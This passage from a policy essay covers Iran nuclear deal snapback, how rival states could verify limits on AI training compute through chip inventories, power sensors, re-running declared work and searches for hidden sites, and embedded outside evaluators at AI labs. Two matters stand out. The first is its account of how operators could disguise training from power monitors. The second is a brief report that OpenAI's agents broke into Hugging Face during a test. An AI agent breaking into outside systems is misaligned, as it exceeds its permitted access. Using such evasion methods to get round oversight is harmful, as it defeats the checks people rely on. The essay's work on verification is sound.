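Iran's Foreign Ministry maintains that the government designed these steps to be reversible. In 2019 this was plausible, because Iran could have sent the surplus uranium abroad within weeks. It became less plausible as Iranian engineers learned to run more advanced centrifuges, because nobody can take that knowledge back. Iran also stopped the deal's special monitoring in 2021, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors may never be able to fill that gap of several years in their records. Dismantling a centrifuge takes days, but even a government that wanted to return to the limits would struggle to prove that it had declared every machine.

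### Snapback in use

Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal avoided this by making the sanctions return by default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

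The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback rule to restore UN sanctions in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost that right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany began the deal's slower dispute process in January 2020 but did not trigger snapback for more than five years. They had good reason to hesitate, because Iran had said it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to abandon its remaining commitments.

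They also had a deadline, because the snapback rule would lapse on 18 October 2025. That July they offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its obligations to the IAEA and took steps to address its highly enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). Iran insisted that the resolution expire on schedule. The three governments triggered snapback on 28 August, and UN sanctions returned a month later.

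Russia called the move unlawful in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025), and Iran argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so had no standing to use its remedies. The argument was still going on in October 2026, when Russia and China voted against the agenda at a Security Council meeting on Iran, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

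The rule restored sanctions over the opposition of two countries with vetoes, as it was designed to do. But it took one month to operate after a six-year delay, and it could not restore knowledge of what Iran was doing. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans acted, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, that Iran's highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. The IAEA's last estimate was about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

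The two sides are again arguing about who should move first. In November 2026 the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said the country would not let inspectors into the damaged sites until its conditions had been met and the war that began in February had ended permanently.

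### Who checks the reward?

Inspectors could usually establish what they were sent to check. They confirmed that missiles had been destroyed, that North Korea had frozen its work at Yongbyon and, the day after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, that Iran was complying. But they checked only whether a party had kept its promise to disarm. Under the INF Treaty and START I, this also covered what each country received in return, because each gave up missiles to get its rival to do the same. North Korea and Iran gave up nuclear work in return for oil, reactors and trade. Inspectors did not check whether those were delivered, and an IAEA report could not make Congress pay for the oil or persuade European banks to lend in Iran.

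Agreements that exchanged different kinds of concessions were also more vulnerable to a change of government. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, but the treaty survived because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations. The US Senate had approved both START I and the INF Treaty by large majorities, whereas it never voted on the Agreed Framework or the Iran deal as treaties. Senate approval probably helped, but it didn't stop Trump from leaving the INF Treaty. The agreements with Moscow were also lucky in their timing, because they began as the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted smaller arsenals. Some of those cuts might have happened without a treaty.

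Negotiators could protect a promised reward by paying part of it to a third party in advance. Suppose sanctions relief was worth $2 billion a month to Iran, and Iran would need 12 months to rebuild what it had dismantled. A $24 billion deposit from the United States, payable to Iran if the United States reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting compliance, would have covered Iran's losses while it rebuilt. Congress probably would not have agreed to this, which suggests that the American promise was not firm.

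If the United States and China both limited their largest training runs, the agreement would be closer to the INF Treaty, since each would benefit from the other's restraint. If the United States instead sold China advanced chips in return for limits on training, the agreement would look more like the Iran deal, except that the United States would be the exposed party, because China could restart a training run in a day and the United States could not take the chips back. The United States would do better to sell the chips in batches, each after a satisfactory inspection and each too small to matter much if the deal then collapsed.

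## What states could check about each other's AI work

Governments could check a limit on AI training much as they checked the missile treaties, by first counting hardware. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

The comparison gets weaker once the chips are running. A missile has one purpose, but the same chip can train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy quickly, so inspectors who missed the training run would be unlikely to find every copy.

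Most plans focus on AI chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the models they were training, and developers would keep records showing how each model was trained. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, which takes about a million chip-months on H100s. Each country would declare its chips and the sites that hold them, and inspectors would confirm the inventory. They would then record what the chips do, re-run some of the declared work to check the records, and search for undeclared sites.

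### Counting the chips

A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives the other side a specific claim to test. Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras could then show whether any chips were removed between visits.

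None of this needs new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Chip exports would be a good place to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and suggests that checks on exported chips could test methods for a wider agreement. The United States already wants to know where its exported chips end up, so these checks would be useful even without a wider agreement.

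States might eventually be able to check where a chip is by timing its replies to a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a government from extracting it.

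An honest inventory reveals to a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is, and in a crisis the list of sites could serve as a list of targets. Location reports from the chips would expose less than visits do, because they might show only a general area.

Counting declared chips also misses any that a country left out. This problem is manageable for new chips because their production depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could monitor these suppliers closely, although China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

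Existing chips are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that roughly a million chips might stay unaccounted for. One government is unlikely to hold them all. If one did, and they were as powerful as H100s, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month.

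### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know how many chips a country has, they can check how the chips' time was used. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, the inspectors check it, and the country passes if the unexplained chip time is too little for a prohibited training run.

A lower cap requires more precise accounts. A country with a million H100s, close to the number of AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, has 12 million chip-months available each year.

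| Cap on a training run | Chip-months needed to reach it | Share of the year's chip time inspectors must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 91.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 99.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 99.92% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 99.992% |

These figures rule out only a run that starts and finishes within the year. A violator could spread the work over several years, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across years.

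The last row is the cap in the MIRI draft treaty, and it is hard to imagine accounts that exact. The draft relies on closer control instead. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000) outside monitored sites. If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which makes the inspectors' job much easier but could shut down a lot of harmless work.

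### Watching the chips from outside

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of evidence that inspectors could use:

1. Security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors, which measure things like power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
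6. Spying and other national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 98 percent of the time. In practice, their failures would probably be less independent. The taps and sensors would both need a trusted computing facility to analyse what they collect, and a government that can frighten its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews.

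Features inside the chips could reveal the most, but both governments would have to trust them. China might suspect a back door in an American design, and the United States might suspect that China had tampered with the chips after delivery. External sensors avoid part of this problem, because the inspectors can own them and fit them to existing chips. Several studies examined these sensors in 2026.

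Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five seconds of readings to distinguish training from the use of finished models (inference) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training. For three of them, the software caught at least 99 percent of attempts without having seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule designed for that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, even when they escaped detection.

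This approach requires inspectors to guess how a cheat might behave. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this with software that learned only what permitted work looked like on an H200 GPU and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

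However, the result depends on the initial recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm will sound almost constantly when the chip does that work, so they will notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may learn to accept training and not sound the alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they know about.

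One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is also far too many for a large site, because 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the chip ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Each alarm would mean only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might be an innocent change of plan. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and his simulated cheats did not adapt to the detector.

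Measuring a whole building might be more practical. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide, they detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and they still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, inspectors who tested 40 sites once a day would have to investigate a false alarm about every 25 days. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to nearly four times as much compute. These results are encouraging but need confirmation at a real data centre.

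### What a power meter can't tell

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. Electricity use is an imprecise measure because some operations use much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the most energy-intensive operations on an Nvidia A100 chip used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, depending mainly on how precisely the chip stored its numbers. An operator can therefore use low-energy operations for the declared work and the energy saved for hidden work.

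Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Even if inspectors know how precise the declared calculations were, there are only two limits on hidden work, which I can write as shares of the same capacity:

- Energy: about 2.14h + 0.26. More declared work gives the operator more energy to save, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle.
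- Time: 2(1 − h). The hidden work has to fit into the time left over, but it can use less precise numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

The two limits are both 1.16 when h is 0.42. In the worst case, then, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do at the declared precision. It may be that no real operator could reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 41 percent. The bound fell to 5.9 percent under their most favourable assumptions, which include letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

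Even a 5.9 percent margin could be too large. An H100 can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^21 operations a month. If H100s behaved like the A100s in the study, a country with a million of them could hide a run of 10^27 operations within that margin in about six and a half months. With a 116 percent margin, it would need only ten days.

Sensors therefore suit a simple rule better than a numerical cap. Governments could allow training only at a few closely inspected sites and let the rest only run finished models. To help enforce this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the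 cables, but wouldn't need to see any code.

Sensors good enough to recognise training might also be good enough for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models, and others have reconstructed users' text. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector stayed about as accurate when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. If the coarser readings also reveal less about the model, inspectors could agree to record nothing finer. Someone should test this before a government has to decide whether to allow the sensors.

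### Re-running the declared work

At sites where training is allowed, inspectors need to know what each training job was. The developer could save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose two consecutive snapshots and repeat the training from the earlier one, using the declared code and data. They would then check whether they arrive at the later one. They need to repeat only part of the job. Re-running 1 percent of a 10^26-operation training run takes 10^24 operations, which a thousand H100s can do in a month.

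The developer must not be able to invent the records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to prevent this. It sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and computes a short fingerprint of all the data that passes. The fingerprints don't reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors keep the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. When inspectors pick a fingerprint to check, the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work.

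Random checks are efficient unless false records are very rare. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance is about 3 percent. A large training run should leave many false records, which makes it easier to catch than a small one.

The checks are useful only if a mismatch is hard to explain away. Chips that repeat the same calculation often give slightly different answers, so a state that falsified its records could blame the mismatch on this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes that excuse for inference by predicting the exact output of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, provided the inspector knows certain settings. The result does not cover training on thousands of chips at once.

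Re-running declared jobs shows that they were genuine, but can't show that there were no others. The design by Cankaya and colleagues deals with this indirectly, by making it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building through the network. It relies on others to make sure nobody carries the results out on a hard drive or connects a hidden cable.

Re-running also exposes more of a developer's secrets than any other check, because the weights, code and data all have to enter the facility that repeats the work. Ideally the facility would report only whether the records matched. Both governments would have to trust its hardware, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues' device doesn't need a shared trusted processor, because it splits the optical signal so that the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors. That helps at the data centre's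 boundary, but the facility that re-runs the work still has to handle the secrets.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo is already building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by a start-up called Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo gives no results for either project. The Lucid site may prove more useful than the pilot, since a government deciding whether to rely on a device needs to know how well it resisted a funded team's attempts to defeat it.

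### Searching for hidden sites

All these checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. Satellites can find the largest unknown sites because those sites give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for its fairly small building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an experimental system that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones.

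The table compares what outsiders might notice with how long the chips would need for a 10^27 run. The last column gives the time they would need two years later to train an equally capable model, assuming that training becomes ten times as efficient each year, the rate that Fist and colleagues consider possible.

| Hidden H100s | Power | What a satellite might see | Months needed today | Months needed in two years |
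|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for the building's size | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Something like a shipping container | 10,000 | 100 |

Today the sites that are easy to hide are too small to matter for a 10^27 cap. Within two years, a site at the edge of what satellites can detect could reach that cap in a month. A violator could also try to disguise a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their estimate of what satellites can see rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

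Electricity records can help, but only if the local utility cooperates, and they are less useful for smaller sites. Millions of ordinary businesses have loads of around 100 kilowatts, while a constant load of 10 megawatts is unusual enough to investigate, though it might be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings, because a violator could spread a training run across several sites. This seems right for new chips. Governments would still have to search for chips already sold, and any that the first inventory missed might stay hidden for as long as they worked.

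### What insiders could reveal

A secret training run needs people as well as chips, and any of those people might report it. Suppose each person who knows about a run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 percent if 200 people know and 18 percent if 20 know.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Both methods are likely to work less well in a country that punishes informers' families. AI could make them less useful everywhere, since a developer whose models do most of the research can share the secret with fewer people.

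Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents and follow shipments of chips without the other government's permission, so they are the natural starting point for checking an agreement between rivals. But their findings are a difficult basis for a staged agreement. If American spies found a hidden data centre, Washington might not be able to show Beijing or a third country how it knew, and Beijing could dismiss the accusation as an excuse for leaving the agreement. Intelligence is often better used to decide where inspectors should look. The agreement would then have to let them visit undeclared sites at short notice.

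### Where the main reports disagree

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most optimistic overview. It finds that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It also finds severe technical and political barriers to verifying some rules, especially those for mobile devices such as weapons, and that research done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

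They reach these conclusions under four pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
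|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that governments could verify today mostly involve sharing things rather than limiting them. A cap on training falls under data-centre rules, which governments couldn't yet verify. The promise that Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be even harder to verify, because it comes closest to the last row of the table.

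Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that governments could eventually have six layers of verification, but that cheaters could probably evade the chip features and external devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also address an easier problem than Harack and colleagues, because they consider only rules about using thousands of chips for several months. They therefore can't say whether verification would still work if dangerous training needed far fewer chips.

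Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the techniques need years of work, but argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments could verify an agreement very soon if they wanted it badly enough. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about how much secrecy governments would give up.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also doubted that training could be recognised from power use if a government was trying to hide it. The tests on the H200 have weakened that objection but not removed it, since neither involved an opponent with a government's resources. The facility-level study suggests that disguising training might be expensive, which could be nearly as valuable as making it impossible.

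Scher and colleagues make the strongest claim. They believe the treaty in their MIRI draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they admit it could expose sensitive information, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. Hidden chips are the main reason to doubt that it would be sufficient. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's 10^24 cap in about three days. One such run might do little harm, since companies have already trained larger models, but nobody could count how many more followed.

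These reports agree on much, including the need to track chips and the value of combining several kinds of evidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share authors. Aaron Scher worked on three of the four, and Miles Brundage on two. Baker and Kulp also helped write some of the 2026 sensor studies, and both H200 experiments used equipment from Amodo. This overlap is probably unavoidable in such a small field, but governments should want tests by people with no stake in the results.

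### When a dangerous model needs less compute

If better algorithms let developers train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a cap meant to limit the same capability has to fall tenfold too. In the accounting example, inspectors would then have to account for 99.2 percent of the country's chip time instead of 91.7 percent. Random checks would have to detect cheating in which a smaller share of the records is false, and fewer people would need to know about a secret project.

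Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first method to fail as the cap is lowered. Tracking new chips should work for longer, because inspectors follow each chip individually, regardless of how many chips a violation requires. A monitor attached to a chip would also still work, but under a lower cap it would matter more whether a small job was a harmless adjustment to an existing model or part of something larger.

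The workload would also grow. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of all kinds worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one team of inspectors could visit 100 sites a year, annual visits would take up to 14 teams at the 10-megawatt threshold and up to 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. Governments could afford this, but they would be inspecting ordinary companies that have no interest in frontier AI, and would probably face much more resistance.

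Training across several sites poses a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which might look too small to matter but could be part of a much larger training run. If a treaty exempted small data centres, a violator could evade it by dividing its chips among exempt sites.

### Which promises each check could support

The table ranges from methods that governments already use to some that exist only on paper.

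| Technique | Status | Intrusiveness | Promise it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work and whistleblowers | In use in other fields | Adversarial, hard to limit | Notices of AI incidents and large training runs |
| Satellite images | Demonstrated for unconcealed sites above about 10 MW | Low | Declarations of large data centres |
| Visits to count chips, with cameras | Available now | Medium, reveals locations and capacity | Chip declarations and caps on chip numbers |
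| Tracking chips from the factory | Proposed | Medium, reveals output and customers | Chip declarations and caps on chip numbers |
| Power meters for whole sites | Demonstrated in simulation only | Low to medium | Sites that may only run finished models |
| Sensors on individual chips | Demonstrated on single chips | Medium to high, may reveal model details | Sites that may only run finished models |
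| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposed | Medium, needs physical access | Sites that may only run finished models |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Designed, with a related pilot under way | Low if the design works | Limits on training |
| Re-running declared work | Demonstrated for finished models, proposed for training | High, handles weights, code and data | Limits on training |
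| Security features inside chips | Basic versions in use, treaty versions proposed | High, could log everything | Limits on training |
| Inspectors watching switched-off chips | Available now | Medium for secrets, high for business | A halt at declared sites |

The first promises on this list are hard to check when a government reports nothing. If it reports an AI incident, others can ask questions and compare the report with what they saw. But no sensor can show that no incident happened, and only intelligence or a whistleblower could reveal an unreported one. This is tolerable for incident notices, because a government gains little by concealing one accident.

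Chip declarations are the deepest commitment that the United States and China could check reasonably well with existing methods, at least for large sites. They would also make every later step easier, because each state needs to know how many chips the other has before it can account for how those chips are used.

A numerical limit on training would take longer to put in place. It needs an inventory, a way to record training, a trusted place to re-run it and a search for hidden sites. The recording method and the trusted place exist only as designs and pilots. A rule that allows most sites only to run finished models could come sooner, because inspectors would only have to recognise training, and early tests suggest they can.

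At a known site, a halt is easier to check than any of these. But it depends most on finding hidden chips, because even a small secret site could be the most advanced AI project in the world while everyone else's chips are off.

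## What AI companies could let outsiders check

Hidden data centres are a smaller problem between companies in the same country, because their suppliers, utilities and landlords keep records that a court can demand. But a rival can't see how a company uses its chips or whether it follows its own safety rules. Checking either requires the company to open its records and let its staff talk.

How much an AI company has to open to outsiders depends on what it has promised. It might promise to follow its published safety practices, to move compute away from research that makes models more capable, or to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

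### Following stated safety practices

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities before its staff start using it. To confirm this, an outsider would need the test results, the date of the tests and the date staff first used the model. The outsider would also want to ask engineers whether anyone had used it earlier, because records can leave things out. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists compliance with safety protocols among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future, though human audits require access and some trust.

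Embedded evaluators would have that access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR, which tests AI models, wrote in October 2026 that outside researchers should ideally see as much of a company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would. Anthropic says its evaluators could also observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

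Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outsiders employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, but in general terms. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

In early October, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Later that month, it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays the details from TechCrunch. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce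 and Goodfire as assessors.

The terms differ a great deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Contact with staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't block |
| Apollo at OpenAI, for four months | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
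| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

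Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the main thing a rival would want to know before making its own restraint depend on OpenAI's. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

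In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The pilots do seem worthwhile, and much better than what came before. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting site Hugging Face during a test. Three researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

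### Who selects, pays and can silence the evaluators

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to keep careless or compromised people away from its model weights, but it could also use this approval power to turn away someone who asks awkward questions. An agreement could require the company to explain each refusal to a neutral body.

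A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group before Accenture became an evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, has asked who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

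Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations either, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment makes an evaluator more independent, but one whose work depends on access still needs the company to invite it back. Evaluators would depend less on the companies they evaluate if every developer paid into a shared fund and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators.

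METR's record suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it bluntly. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

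An outside evaluator's right to publish matters most when its findings are unfavourable. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has a similar right, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

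These rights would let a rival tell a clean report from an incomplete one. The safest rule for a conditional commitment would be to treat "we could not assess this" as a failure. Otherwise a company could unlock the next step by withholding the evidence.

Employees may also choose to keep quiet. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they will discourage others from speaking. Outsiders with a right to interview staff would learn little if the staff thought they could lose their jobs for being candid.

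Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right if the aim is to check everything, but six people could still check one well-defined promise, such as whether a company tested a model before putting it to use.

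### Moving compute away from capability research

A company could follow all its safety practices and still race. To show that it had slowed down, it would have to reveal something about its research, and the easiest thing to measure is how much compute the research uses.

Dean and Larsen (17 November 2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular public accounts of how AI companies use their chips. Each company would log every job, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time, and who or what started it. For research jobs, the log would point to the code and data. For work done by a finished model, it would name the model and usually keep the transcript, unless a customer's contract forbids keeping data.

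The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, using both AI and people. "Capabilities" covers anything that helps to make models more capable, including experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself and the work that internal models do in support of these. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

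| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A companion illustration puts capabilities at 66 percent of compute without pacing, presumably by adding the 2 percent that feeds into training. With pacing, that share falls to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. This shift is an attractive feature of the plan because a company that slows down could sell the compute it frees instead of leaving its chips idle. The company would give up less than in a pause, so it would be less tempted to cheat.

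The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with its method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a twentieth of that compute really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79 percent of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

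Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen propose first including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then moving them to documents that carry real penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They think this would also prompt a lot of checking inside the company, since a chief executive who is liable for a false figure will want to be sure it is right.

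### How far to trust the 6 percent

Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. That figure assumes auditing measures beyond the basic method of logging and classification, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. They present the figure as the conclusion of an argument, not the result of a trial audit.

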